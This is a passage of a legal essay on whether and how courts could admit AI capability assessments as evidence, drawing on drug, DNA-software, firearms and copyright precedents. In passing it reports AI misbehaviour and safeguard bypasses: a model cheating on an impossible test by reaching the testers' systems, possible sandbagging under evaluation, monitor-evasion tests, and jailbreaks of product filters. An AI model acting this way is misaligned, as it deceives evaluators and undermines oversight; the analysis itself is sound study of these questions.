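American courts have some experience of deciding what a drug can do when nobody has tested it properly. The Controlled Substance Analogue Enforcement Act of 1986 covers new drugs that are not yet on the official lists. Broadly, the prosecutor must prove that the drug's chemical structure is "substantially similar" to that of a listed one. The prosecutor must also prove that its effect is substantially similar or stronger, or that the defendant presented it as having such an effect or intended it to. There is often no controlled study in humans, so government pharmacologists infer the effect from animal experiments, laboratory tests on cell receptors and the structure of the molecule, much as AI testers infer danger from substitute tasks.

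Experts regularly disagree in these trials, but this usually has not prevented a conviction. In *United States v. Brown* (2005), a federal appeals court upheld convictions over an industrial solvent that people took as a drug, although the two sides' experts disagreed about how similar it was to the listed drug GHB. In *United States v. Forbes* (1992), however, a trial judge in Colorado dismissed the charges because scientists, including some of the government's own, could not agree whether the chemical structures were similar or even how to decide. Later courts have mostly declined to follow *Forbes*. If courts treated AI the same way, the jury would normally decide a dispute between two qualified experts over an assessment. The lack of any accepted method would be a more serious objection, and a defendant could raise it against the "most domains" test in the American superintelligence bill.

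In *United States v. Makkar* (2015), two shopkeepers had sold a synthetic drug, and the trial judge told jurors that if the men knew the drug had a similar effect to a listed one, they could infer that the men also knew it had a similar structure. The appeals court, in an opinion by the future Supreme Court justice Neil Gorsuch, reversed the convictions because structure and effect were separate elements and the government had to prove knowledge of each. By analogy, if an AI offence required both high general ability and a specific dangerous skill, an executive's knowledge of the model's general ability, for example from its perplexity score, would not prove that the executive knew about the dangerous skill.

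The analogy is limited because a drug case compares one molecule with another that the law has already listed, whereas the AI bills name no model for comparison. In English law, the Psychoactive Substances Act 2016 is closer to the bills. It covers any substance "capable of producing a psychoactive effect", with some exemptions, regardless of what the substance resembles. Prosecutors have won convictions under it, with receptor tests as part of their evidence. But affecting someone's mental state is a low threshold, and scientists have a good idea of which receptors matter. An expert who testifies that a model could disempower humanity has to meet a much higher threshold, with no equivalent of the receptor test.

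## Would a judge let the jury hear the assessment?

The defence would almost certainly ask the judge to exclude an expert's testimony that a model is dangerous. A federal judge would normally hold a hearing without the jury, listen to experts from both sides and apply Rule 702. No judge appears to have ruled on a capability assessment in a criminal trial. The closest decisions concern software that interprets DNA, and most of them favour the prosecution. They suggest that a judge would admit the results of a careful test, but might well stop the expert from drawing broad conclusions.

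### What Rule 702 requires

The party calling an expert has to show that the witness is qualified, by training or experience for example, and that four conditions hold:

- The expert's specialised knowledge will help the jury.
- The testimony rests on sufficient facts or data.
- It is the product of reliable principles and methods.
- The opinion reflects a reliable application of those methods to the facts of the case.

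Since December 2023, the rule has explicitly required the party to show that each of these conditions is more likely than not met. The Supreme Court had already set that standard for preliminary questions of fact in *Bourjaily v. United States* (1987). But Jesse Furman, a federal judge in New York who chairs the committee that drafts changes to the evidence rules, writes in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (2026) that many courts had treated the conditions as questions of weight. They admitted doubtful testimony and let the jury decide how far to believe it. The committee now proposes to write the same standard into Rule 104(a), which covers preliminary rulings generally (U.S. Courts, 2026).

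The 2023 amendment also reworded the last condition so that it applies to the expert's opinion, because some experts used sound methods and then claimed too much. JD Supra quotes the committee's advice, in a note on the amendment, that forensic experts avoid claims of absolute certainty if their method is subjective. A specialist who watched a model break into a browser could describe the attack, but the judge would have good reason to exclude the specialist's claim that the model could certainly close any hospital in the country.

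The standard for letting the jury hear the evidence is "more likely than not", which is much lower than the standard for convicting. A judge who thought a method only slightly more likely than not to be reliable could admit the testimony, but a jury with the same view and no other evidence should acquit.

### Daubert, Joiner and Kumho Tire

*Daubert* was a civil case about Bendectin, a morning-sickness drug that two families blamed for birth defects. The Supreme Court said a judge might ask whether a scientific method can be tested, whether other scientists have reviewed it, how often it goes wrong, whether standards control its use, and whether the relevant scientists generally accept it. Judges may give these factors different weights and consider others.

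In *Joiner*, the case about the gap between data and opinion, an electrician blamed his lung cancer on PCBs, chemicals he had been exposed to in electrical equipment. His experts relied partly on studies in which infant mice injected with huge doses developed a different kind of cancer. The trial judge excluded the experts' testimony, and the Supreme Court upheld the decision. A prosecutor has a similar problem when using a model's performance on a practice network to argue what it could do to a hospital's network.

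*Kumho Tire v. Carmichael* (1999) extended the judge's duty to experts who rely on skill and experience. The expert in that case had looked at a burst tyre, felt it, and concluded that it was defective. Many conclusions about AI models also rest on skill and experience. A hacker with twenty years' experience may be right that a model's attacks would work on real companies, but would have to explain to the judge how that experience leads to the conclusion.

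### The precedent of DNA software

When several people have touched a gun, their DNA mixes, and a human examiner often can't separate it. Programs such as STRmix and TrueAllele separate it statistically. They report a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the mixture is if the defendant contributed to it than if a random person did.

Police in Michigan found a pistol in a chest belonging to Daniel Gissantaner's roommate. The DNA program STRmix attributed 7% of the DNA on it, some eight or nine cells, to a person whose profile matched Gissantaner's, with a likelihood ratio of 49 million to 1. The trial judge excluded the evidence, mainly because the state police laboratory had not properly validated the program for such a complex sample (Duke Law, 2020). The government appealed before trial, as prosecutors may when they lose such a ruling, and won in the federal appeals court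 that covers Michigan (Sutton, 2021, *United States v. Gissantaner*). The opinion quotes Rule 702 as it stood before the 2023 amendment, so a defence lawyer might call it out of date. That argument has been harder to make since March 2026, when the appeals court for Pennsylvania and its neighbours agreed with nearly all of the *Gissantaner* opinion (Bove, 2026, *United States of America v. Hunter Ryan Anderson*). That case involved a likelihood ratio of 11.5 trillion from another DNA program, TrueAllele.

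Neither decision binds the courts of California, where several leading AI companies are based. The appeals court there, the Ninth Circuit, reached the opposite result in *United States v. Russell* (2024), though that decision sets no precedent. The court held that admitting STRmix without a hearing was not a harmless error, relying largely on a draft government report that expressed doubt about whether accepted criteria existed for complex mixtures. Bove found *Russell* unpersuasive, partly because the final report omitted that doubt. A prosecutor in San Francisco would still be unwise to skip the hearing.

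### Applying the Daubert factors to an AI model

Scientists test DNA software by mixing samples from known people and checking whether the program identifies the right ones. Sutton held that this made STRmix testable, and that complaints about how well a laboratory had tested it were generally matters for cross-examination. Parts of a capability assessment would meet the testability requirement as easily. If an expert says that a model can turn a particular browser flaw into a working attack, anyone with the model and the browser can test that claim.

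For broader findings, testers have no equivalent of the known mixture. There is no model that everyone agrees could shut down a hospital, so testers can't check whether their assessment would detect one. Researchers have trained models to hide a skill unless the prompt contains a password, then checked whether testers could recover the skill. That experiment shows whether testers miss abilities, but a criminal court worries more about false alarms. A better check for a trial would be to assess a model that had memorized the test's answers but lacked the underlying skill, and see whether testers wrongly concluded that it was dangerous.

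Peer review is a weaker point for the prosecutor. More than 50 peer-reviewed articles had dealt with STRmix by the time of the hearing in *Gissantaner*. People who hadn't helped develop the program had done at least two of those studies. Sutton thought that ample, because anonymous reviewers provide some independence even when developers run the study. In the TrueAllele case, the government produced 42 validation studies, but only eight had been peer-reviewed, and the government's own witness had helped write seven of those. An AI company usually publishes a system card with the model, before any journal could have reviewed it, so the prosecutor would have to rely on published research about the tests themselves.

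That research often leaves out what a court would need. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) audited 18,574 papers that evaluated language models in fields such as medicine, law and coding. Some recent models can reason at length before answering, and users can often turn this on or off. Only 21.2% of the full-text papers on such models disclosed which setting was used. Just 18.4% of all full-text papers gave the date of testing. More than half of the abstracts drew conclusions about "AI" in general, although the researchers had tested particular models.

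The median paper also tested models 10.45 points behind the best available on the Epoch index, about 1.3 times the gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. Gringras and Salahshoor had to estimate many of the testing dates, and in the 746 papers that stated a date, the median gap was only 3.52 points. A defence lawyer could use the audit to argue that publication means little in this field, since nobody can repeat a test without knowing the settings. The prosecutor could answer that testing old models makes AI look weaker than it is, so the literature is more likely to miss a danger than to report one that doesn't exist. The prosecutor could also point out that the audit covers ordinary applied research, which is very different from a specialist team's assessment of one model. Gringras and Salahshoor propose a 13-item checklist for reporting what was tested and how, and testers who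 expect to go to court would benefit from following it or something similar.

The contrast with DNA is greatest on error rates. In one study using the DNA of 300,000 people who had not contributed to a mixture, STRmix wrongly linked about 1% of them to the mixture, mostly with low ratios. TrueAllele's error rate in a 2014 study was 0.005%, and the government's expert put the rate for human examiners at between 2% and 6%. Nobody can give such a figure for capability findings. To calculate one, researchers would need a long list of past findings and a way to tell which were wrong. They can seldom tell, because a company that believes a model is dangerous adds safeguards, which prevent the harm that would have confirmed the finding.

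Error rates are easier to measure for single tasks. A program can check whether an attack gave the model control of a computer, and testers can measure how often the program is wrong. They need to do so because these programs can be unreliable, as OpenAI found with the one that marked its browser test.

The defence would also point to the testers' many choices about prompts, tools and attempts. Bove rejected a similar complaint about TrueAllele, whose operators choose how many contributors to assume and how often to run the program. The same court had earlier accepted fingerprint comparison, in which examiners use a subjective sliding scale. The defendant also argued that software averages about six errors per thousand lines, but this didn't help because counsel never tied that average to TrueAllele. The defence in an AI case would therefore do better to show that this particular model had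 been exposed to the test's answers than to argue that models often are.

DNA laboratories have had common standards for decades, including 2015 guidelines and a 2020 American national standard for validating this kind of software. AI testers are only beginning to write theirs. In January 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) issued draft guidance on choosing, running and reporting automated tests of language models. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of outside testing organisations, has a standard that covers independence, access to the model and openness about results. Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, commit to valid and reproducible evaluations, with enough elicitation to match what a realistic misuser could manage.

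An expert who followed such documents could show the judge that the procedure was not invented for the trial. But none of them sets the score at which a model legally counts as dangerous, and the defence would press that point. A judge could still admit the assessment without settled standards. Bove cites an earlier decision in which his court accepted an expert despite a rival's criticism that the field "lacked measurable standards."

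Whether a method is generally accepted depends on whose opinion counts. In the TrueAllele case, defence experts testified that computer scientists and software engineers did not accept the program. The court replied that the relevant community was people who interpret forensic DNA. A prosecutor would similarly ask the judge to consult people who assess AI models for a living, most of whom would accept that a good hacking exercise measures hacking ability. But many of these assessors work for AI companies or sell tests to them, and they have accepted the methods mainly as a guide to precautions. A judge might reasonably doubt that they accept the same methods as proof of a crime. OpenAI and Anthropic have publicly disagreed about perplexity, so that measure would be a poor candidate for general acceptance under any definition of the community.

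### What a judge would probably admit

A judge can admit part of an assessment and exclude the rest. In a case about a model like Astra, the judge would most likely let the jury hear what the model did, on which targets, and with how much help. The expert could probably add that the model would do similar things to similar software. A claim about hospitals would need further evidence, such as tests on networks arranged like a hospital's or testimony from someone who defends hospital networks.

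Rule 702 also requires the expert to have applied the method reliably to the case at hand. In *Gissantaner*, the laboratory had tried STRmix on a mixture in which the smallest contributor supplied 4% of the DNA, which is harder to analyze than the mixture at issue, where the figure was 7%. An AI tester should likewise be able to show that the assessment works on models about as capable as the defendant's model. If nearly every earlier model failed a test, nobody has had much chance to learn what a high score means.

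Even reliable evidence can mislead a jury, and under Rule 403 a judge may exclude it if the risk of unfair prejudice or confusion substantially outweighs its value as proof. Sutton suggested that a judge worried about likelihood ratios could control how the lawyers describe them. A judge should take the same care with OpenAI's label "Critical", which is a company's category for deciding on safeguards but which jurors could easily mistake for a finding that the model was illegal. The judge could let the expert describe the tests without using the word, unless the prosecutor needed it to prove what executives knew. Judges also generally stop experts from telling a jury that something meets a legal definition, so an expert might be allowed to say that a model doubled the speed of some research but not that it was a "superintelligence precursor".

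### Do judges apply the rule strictly to prosecutors?

Criminal courts may apply the Daubert factors less strictly than their wording suggests. D. Michael Risinger, a law professor, reviewed reported decisions in 2000 and found that civil defendants won most of their challenges to the other side's experts, while criminal defendants almost always lost. Judges continued to admit bite-mark comparisons after the National Academy of Sciences reported in 2009 that the method lacked adequate scientific support. In 2015 the FBI acknowledged that its examiners had given erroneous testimony about hair comparison in at least 90% of the trial transcripts reviewed by then.

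Scientists have tried to get the rule changed for this reason. According to an inside account in Judicature of the 2023 amendment, Eric Lander, who co-chaired a review of forensic science for the president's science advisers, asked whether the rules committee could "change a comma" in Rule 702, which would have given it an excuse to attach a long note about forensic evidence. The answer was no, because notes may only explain real changes to a rule.

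The usual defence of a lenient approach is that cross-examination will expose bad science, and Sutton relied heavily on this argument. Gissantaner could still attack the laboratory's work, run his own tests and argue that eight or nine cells might have reached the gun through his roommate. The argument is good when a method has already been shown to work and some details are disputed, but it is poor for hair comparison, because the examiners sounded confident, the jurors had no way to check them, and most of the defendants could not afford a rival expert. The 2023 amendment ought to stop judges from relying on cross-examination instead of deciding whether the method is reliable. *Anderson* suggests that many disputes will still go to the jury after the judge has made that decision.

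Unlike most criminal defendants, an AI company could hire the leading experts in the field, and may already employ them. Its lawyers would challenge the assessment the way a drug manufacturer challenges expert evidence in a civil claim, and Risinger found that such challenges usually succeeded. A lone developer charged over a model built at home would be in much the same position as the defendants in the hair cases. If the first judge to admit a weak assessment does so in a case where the defendant could not afford to contest it, later judges may cite the ruling as a sign that courts accept the method.

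### Proposed Rule 707

Federal rule-makers have spent three years on a separate problem, evidence that an AI system produces. Rule 702 applies to witnesses, so if a clerk prints out a face-recognition program's result, no expert has testified and the program's errors may go unexamined. In August 2025 the rule-makers published a draft Rule 707, under which "machine-generated" evidence offered without an expert would have to meet Rule 702's standards.

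The committee held two hearings and received more than 70 written comments, according to an agenda from the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026). Civil-liberties lawyers said that the problem was already occurring in criminal cases. Others thought a rule was premature, and most commentators thought "machine-generated" was too broad. According to Lexvisio (2026), a company's website, the American Bar Association called the proposal redundant because the existing rules already cover sophisticated computer analysis. On 7 May 2026 the committee rewrote the draft so that it covered only artificial intelligence, ordinarily required an expert to explain the system, and required the party using the evidence to give notice. Furman explains that these changes would require a new round of public comment. The committee decided instead to consult technologists and lawyers in the autumn.

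The parent committee therefore could not vote on Rule 707 in June, and the U.S. Courts report from September lists the rule only as under "continued consideration". The meeting with outside specialists was due on 15 October. That day, Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law’s AI Problem* (2026) carried the abstract of an article by the law professor Jeffrey Bellin, who thinks the original proposal has failed. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest*, from the autumn, describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the wider project, amid worries that it would burden litigators, that rule-making is slow and that AI is hard to define. On the usual timetable, a revived rule would be unlikely to take effect before December 2029.

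The delay would make little difference to a prosecution over a model's capabilities. The prosecutor would call a human expert to explain the tests, and Rule 702 would apply to that expert with or without Rule 707. The draft was also written for AI output that somebody offers as a correct answer. If a model wrote a virus during testing, the prosecutor would offer the virus as a product of the test, like the bullets from Harold Staples's rifle, and the expert would explain what it shows.

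If the testers had used one model to mark another's work, the marks would be opinions, and under Rule 702 the expert relying on them would have to show that the marking model was reliable. Bellin's abstract makes the same point about AI tools in general. Bellin worries about witnesses who are not experts, because no rule directly stops a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT identified the culprit. An officer in an AI case might ask a model whether it could build a biological weapon and read its reply to the jury. A model's answer about its own abilities is poor evidence of them, and a judge should exclude it, but without Rule 707 the legal ground for doing so is less obvious.

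An employee who had watched a model at work could describe what happened without qualifying as an expert. According to the official notes published by GovInfo (2023), witnesses need expert status only for testimony of the type that Rule 702 traditionally covers. The employee could therefore testify that the model took control of the server at four o'clock, but the claim that it could take control of most servers is an opinion that calls for an expert.

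The prosecutor would also have to show that the logs and transcripts were genuine. The standard for this is low, although almost anyone can now forge a transcript. The committee is holding a stricter rule, Rule 901(c), in reserve. Under that rule, if one side produced real evidence that AI had fabricated an item, the side offering the item would have to prove that it was more likely than not genuine. Demand for such a rule still seems small, since only 15 of 931 surveyed judges had faced a challenge of this kind, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake* (2026).

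### State courts and the Frye test

Several of the bills that would punish AI companies are state proposals, and states have their own evidence rules. Most states follow something like *Daubert*. Florida does, so if the attorney general's proposal became law, its courts would ask roughly the questions set out above. New York, Illinois, Pennsylvania and a few others still use the test from *Frye v. United States* (1923), and California has its own version of that test. Under *Frye*, the judge asks whether scientists in the field generally accept a new method, and doesn't otherwise decide whether it is sound.

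The test may be harder for a prosecutor to meet with a new kind of evidence. In 2020 a federal appeals court accepted a DNA program called the Forensic Statistical Tool, although only one laboratory had used it. That year New York's highest court held in *People v. Williams* that a trial judge should not have admitted results from the same program without a *Frye* hearing. The judges were uneasy that the laboratory vouching for the program had also developed it. They would presumably be just as uneasy about a danger threshold that one AI company wrote and no other company used. Two years later the New York court accepted TrueAllele, which had a longer record. A widely used hacking benchmark might be admitted on the same basis, but an assessment built for a single model probably would not be.

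### England and Wales

England has no statutory equivalent of Rule 702. Under the common law, an expert may testify about matters outside the jury's ordinary knowledge if the opinion has a sufficiently reliable scientific basis. In 2011 the Law Commission, which advises the government on law reform, recommended a statutory test of reliability, partly because judges were admitting expert evidence too readily. The government declined. The judiciary then put many of the Commission's proposed factors into a practice direction, under which judges should consider the quality of the data, the validity of the method, the margin of uncertainty and whether other experts have reviewed the work.

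These factors resemble Daubert's, but English courts have applied them fairly leniently. In *R v Dlugosz* (2013) the Court of Appeal allowed experts to give opinions about mixed DNA without statistics, provided that the jury understood the limits of those opinions. An English judge might therefore admit evidence from a cautious AI expert whose method had no known error rate. The judge could still exclude the evidence under the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 if admitting it would make the trial unfair.

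An expert witness in an English court also owes the court a duty that overrides any duty to the side paying the fee, and must set out the range of opinion on a disputed question. An expert who gave the jury the highest score from OpenAI's laboratory-biology questions, for example, would almost certainly have to mention that other defensible ways of counting gave lower scores.

In England, the 1984 Act once required anyone relying on a computer record to prove that the computer had been working properly. Parliament repealed the requirement in 1999, and courts went back to presuming that a computer works unless there is evidence that it doesn't. The presumption helped to convict hundreds of people who ran local post offices, after faults in an accounting system called Horizon made their accounts show shortfalls. They seldom had the records they needed to prove the faults. In January 2025 the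 Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on how to change the law, and a lawyer preparing a case would need to check whether it has changed since.

If the presumption still applied, a prosecutor would not have to prove that the clocks, logs and servers in an AI test had worked, but the presumption would not help prove that the test measured a dangerous ability. As far as anyone knows, the software that leaked "single_true" to OpenAI's models ran as its programmers had written it, and the scores were still misleading.

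## How hard may testers push a model before the result stops describing the product?

After a judge admits an assessment, the jury still has to decide what the testers assessed. They might have typed one question into a chatbot and recorded the answer, or they might have spent weeks building tools for the model, removed its safeguards and trained it further, which would probably have produced a much higher score. The elicitation gap is the difference between what a model shows in a given test and what it could show with more or better elicitation. A prosecutor wants the testers to close this gap, but the defence will argue that they closed it by building something the company never sold.

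### The elicitation ladder

Testers' methods can be ranked roughly by effort. The simplest is to ask the model to do the task in plain words, as an ordinary customer would. An expert can get more out of it by rewording the request or supplying worked examples. Testers can then add tools and a scaffold, give the model many attempts, and remove its safeguards. The method that takes the most effort is training the model further on examples of the task. An attacker who downloads an open-weight model, whose developer has published its trained parameters, can skip the earlier steps and start with further training.

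Even small changes to a test can alter its result. In a 2025 study by Hochlehnert and colleagues, cited by Gringras and Salahshoor, models' rankings in mathematical reasoning changed with the format of the prompt, the random seed and even the hardware. When Anthropic tested its 5.1 model on its public website, the safety instructions that the website adds to each conversation improved the model's handling of harmful requests. A tester who connects to the model without those instructions is therefore testing a slightly different product.

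The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) that the best scaffolds by outside developers raised the average success rate on a software-engineering test by almost 40% in late 2024, compared with a basic scaffold. The advantage later shrank. AISI's staff also spent two weeks improving the scaffold for one leading model, which raised its success rate on a set of hacking tasks by nearly 10 percentage points. The model then needed only about 13% as many tokens to reach a success rate of 25%, so a good scaffold also saves an attacker money.

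In 2024, METR estimated that OpenAI's later training of GPT-4 had raised its success rate on METR's agent tasks by about 26 percentage points, roughly the same as the gain from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. METR's own work on prompts and tools added about 8 points, which could have been due to chance. Gringras and Salahshoor cite METR for a stronger claim, that elicitation matters much more than the model version on some agent tasks.

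Removing safeguards can matter more than any of this, because a model that refuses a task scores zero on it. AISI's experts found a way around the safeguards of every system they had tested, and the answers they got were nearly as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards. Bypassing the safeguards took them 10 minutes on one model, using a publicly known weakness, but more than seven hours on a model released six months later, which required a new technique.

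Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 reports that Mythos 5 scored below its predecessor, Mythos Preview, on tests of whether a model can evade monitoring. After Anthropic optimized the prompts automatically or trained the model on successful attempts, Mythos 5 came close to its predecessor's ordinary score. Further training doesn't always make a model dangerous, though. Before publishing its open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025, OpenAI trained a copy to be as harmful as possible in biology and hacking. The copy still did worse than o3, which OpenAI had rated below its "High" danger level.

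Small shortfalls in elicitation can compound. Gringras and Salahshoor calculate that if nine independent aspects of a test each bring out 95% of what a model could do, the whole test brings out 0.95⁹, or 63%. They warn that the aspects interact in practice, so an expert should not use the formula to scale up a defendant's score.

### One model above and below a threshold

Suppose a statute banned any AI system that "captures 70% of the flags" on ExploitBench, the test built on flaws in Chrome's V8 engine. The test divides an attack into 16 steps, or flags, from making the program crash to taking full control of it. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 five attempts at each of 41 flaws, with the model's safeguards off. Anthropic then repeated the test with software that prompted the model to continue whenever it stopped early.

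| What the testers assess | Flags captured | Banned at 70%? |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 as the public gets it | about 40% | No |
| Mythos 5, safeguards off, average attempt | 65% | No |
| Mythos 5, safeguards off, with reminders to keep trying | 67% | No |
| Mythos 5, safeguards off, with reminders and three attempts combined | 78% | Yes |

The 65% and 67% come from dividing Anthropic's averages by 16, which assumes that every flag was available for every flaw. In the last row, Anthropic appears to have counted a flag if any of three attempts captured it. The figure for Fable is an estimate. Of 410 attempts at this test, 407 triggered Fable's filters. When a request triggers those filters in Anthropic's apps, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. Anthropic therefore treats Fable's hacking results as nearly identical to those of Opus 4.8, which captured 40% of the flags.

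A criminal can try three times, so the 78% figure is probably the best measure of the danger. But if the statute didn't mention repeated attempts, the defence could argue that a system "captures" only what it captures in one attempt. The verdict would then depend on which row of the table the jury chose.

A different test could reverse the result for Fable. In CyberGym, a model receives a description of a known flaw and has to reproduce it. Mythos 5 succeeded 83.8% of the time and Opus 4.8 78.1%. With a threshold of 70% on that test, Fable would probably be illegal even with its filters working, because Opus 4.8, which answers in its place, would exceed the threshold. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) describes Opus 4.8 as unable to complete the high-risk requests that Fable hands over, which seems too strong given these scores. A business using Fable through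 Anthropic's programming interface, where no other model takes over by default, might get no answer to the same request.

### Are Fable and Mythos one thing or two?

Anthropic still sells one underlying model as two products, according to its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Anyone can use Fable, but organisations doing beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedical research have to apply for Mythos. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a review of the system card, that the only difference is Mythos's more permissive safeguards, mainly in those two fields.

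On a charge of developing or possessing a dangerous model, Fable and Mythos would therefore probably count as one model. On a charge of supplying one, they would count as two products, and an acquittal over Fable would be little help in defending a charge over Mythos. Anthropic could argue that it supplies Mythos only to customers it has vetted. If the ban were based purely on capability, that would be a reason for a lighter sentence but not a defence, unless the statute made an exception.

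The prosecutor would argue that a capability skilled users can reach is a capability of the model, and could quote Anthropic in support. Anthropic explains in the system card that it tested Mythos 5 with its safeguards off because this was most relevant to assessing the risk. When it launched Fable 5 in June, Anthropic also wrote that "Fable 5's capabilities" could cause serious damage if someone misused them without the safeguards.

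The defence would argue that testers who switch off the filters, write a scaffold and retrain the model have built a different system, which may exist only in their laboratory. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) states that Fable "provides no such unique offensive capabilities", meaning those it had just attributed to Mythos. "Fable" could mean either the underlying model or the finished product, and a criminal statute would have to specify which one it covers.

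The prosecutor has the better argument if testers only remove something the company added, such as a filter, but the defence does if they teach the model something it didn't know. Scaffolds are harder to judge. A jury could reasonably treat a free scaffold that thousands of people use as part of the normal way to use the model. But if government specialists spent months writing one and filled it with their own hacking knowledge, much of the credit for a success belongs to them.

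A sensible limit on testers' effort would depend on whom the law is meant to stop. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) makes this point about safety policies. It credits one developer with promising to use prompting, fine-tuning and tools in its tests, but objects that the developer didn't link these methods to the effort real attackers would make. A law against models that help amateurs would justify less elicitation than a law against models that help foreign intelligence services.

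There has already been a similar dispute over Fable, though not in a criminal court. On 12 June 2026, three days after the launch, the US government put export controls on both models after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable's safeguards and got it to identify several software flaws and write code to exploit one. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationalities quickly enough to comply, so it suspended both models for everyone. It then tried the same tasks on other models. By Anthropic's account, many weaker models could find the same flaws, and every model it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit.

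The government lifted the controls on 30 June. By then, Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the filter also flags harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic had an obvious interest in finding the incident minor, but its comparison would still be useful at a trial. If a much weaker model succeeds with the same prompts and tools, success doesn't show that the defendant's model is unusually dangerous.

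### Why a success proves more than a failure

A working attack written in a fair test shows that the model can write one, but a failure shows only that the testers couldn't get it to succeed with the skill, tools and time they had. AISI acknowledges that it may underestimate what models can do, because it often can't train them further, doesn't always build a special scaffold, and doesn't give them as much computing time as it could. For the prosecutor, one genuine success can therefore outweigh many failures, unless the statute requires the model to succeed reliably or easily.

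However, the success has to be genuine. AISI describes a hacking test that was impossible to solve because its staff had set it up wrongly. The model tried so persistently to cheat that it ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's testing systems, which set off a security alert. If such an attempt worked, the score might show a success on an impossible task.

After further training, it may be unclear whether the testers revealed an ability or taught it. The number of examples the model needed is a rough guide. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt and colleagues, 2024) found that training on a few good examples was often enough to recover skills hidden behind a password. If a model starts writing working attacks after training on a few examples, it probably had most of the ability already. If it needs many thousands, the defence can fairly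 say that the testers taught it.

Models can also perform differently when they suspect a test. According to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 nearly always considered that it might be in an evaluation. A model that suspects this could hold back, though the evidence so far is limited. In AISI's earlier work, some models deliberately underperformed when told to, but AISI had not caught any doing so unprompted, and Anthropic's monitoring found no instance in Mythos 5. Holding back would make a model's failures even weaker evidence without weakening the evidence from its successes. A model that thinks it is attacking a practice network may also do things it would refuse to do to a real one. That would undermine evidence about the model's tendencies, but the attack would still show what it can do.

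### Machine guns that are "readily restored"

American courts have had to decide how much work it can take to restore a gun's automatic fire before the law stops treating it as a machine gun. The National Firearms Act's definition covers a weapon that fires automatically, is designed to, or "can be readily restored" to do so. In *United States v. Smith* (1973), a federal appeals court held that a disabled gun met this definition even though restoring it would take about eight hours in a properly equipped machine shop.

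*United States v. One TRW, Model M14* (2006) concerned a military rifle that an expert could restore in no more than six hours. The appeals court said judges should consider these factors:

- how long the work takes
- how difficult it is
- what expertise it requires
- what tools it requires
- whether extra parts are needed and how easy they are to get
- how much it costs
- how far someone has altered the weapon
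- whether the work would damage it.

The court ruled for the government. But the government was suing to confiscate the rifle rather than prosecuting its owner, so it only had to show that its case was more likely true than not. In an earlier confiscation case, *United States v. Seven Miscellaneous Firearms* (1980), a trial judge decided that guns were not readily restorable when restoring them required a master gunsmith and about $65,000 of equipment.

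A jury could apply nearly all of these factors to a model. Getting around safeguards in ten minutes with a publicly known weakness would surely count as "readily". The seven hours that AISI's specialists needed would fit within the working day in *Smith*, but few criminals have their skills. An attack that required a rented data centre would look more like the $65,000 workshop.

The word "restored" is a problem for prosecutors because it suggests that the gun fired automatically before. Removing a filter is reasonably equivalent to restoring a gun, since the model had the ability before the company added the filter, but teaching the model a new skill is not. The American superintelligence bill avoids this problem by using "modified".

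In *United States v. Olofson* (2009), the dispute was about how the rifle was tested. David Olofson had lent the rifle to another man, and it fired in bursts at a shooting range. A government examiner tested it with military-grade ammunition and could not get it to fire automatically. In a second test, he used civilian ammunition, which has more sensitive primers (the small charges that set off the powder), and the rifle fired automatically. A jury convicted Olofson of knowingly transferring a machine gun, and the appeals court upheld the conviction.

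Changing the ammunition made the second test closer to real use than the first, although making the change after a failed test looks suspicious. People normally take civilian ammunition to a shooting range, and the rifle had already fired bursts at one. AI testers could defend a change of scaffold in the same way if they could show that real users have the new scaffold. A change that took the test further from what users do would be harder to defend. In either case, the jury should hear about the failed test.

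English firearms law sets a clearer limit on the tester. Under the Firearms Act 1982, an imitation gun is "readily convertible" only if someone could convert it without special skill in making or adapting firearms, using tools that people commonly use for work on their homes. In *R v Bewley* (2012), an expert had made a starting pistol fire a pellet by clamping it in a vice and striking it with a punch and mallet. The Court of Appeal quashed the conviction. If Parliament defined a dangerous model in a similar way, a prosecutor could not rely on what AISI's specialists achieved after two weeks' work on a scaffold, unless someone had since published the scaffold for amateurs to use.

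### Getting books and lyrics out of models

Copyright cases raise a similar question, because the owner of a text may have to work hard to get a model to reproduce it. These are civil cases, with a lower standard of proof. When *The New York Times* sued OpenAI in December 2023, it attached 100 examples of GPT-4 reproducing long passages from its articles. OpenAI replied that the newspaper had needed tens of thousands of attempts and had prompted the model with parts of the articles. In April 2025 the judge let the main copyright claims go ahead. At that stage he had to assume the newspaper's allegations were true, so he did not decide whether its prompting was fair.

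In *Kadrey v. Meta* (2025), authors sued Meta for training its Llama models on their books. Neither side's expert could get Llama to produce more than 50 words from any of the books, even with prompts designed to extract memorized text. The judge therefore rejected the argument that Llama harmed the authors by reproducing their work, and Meta won.

Llama could have memorized books despite the failure. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper et al., 2025) reports that, for passages covering about 42% of the first Harry Potter novel, one of the Llama models was more likely than not to continue the text word for word for 50 tokens.

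Some of the same researchers then tested products on sale to the public in *Extracting books from production language models* (2026). They recovered about 77% of the same novel from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro without having to get around its safeguards. They recovered about 96% from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but only by submitting many variations of a request until one got past its safeguards. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 needed far more attempts and yielded only about 4%. A court that allowed only plain requests would have concluded that Gemini could reproduce the most of the book, although Claude could reproduce more.

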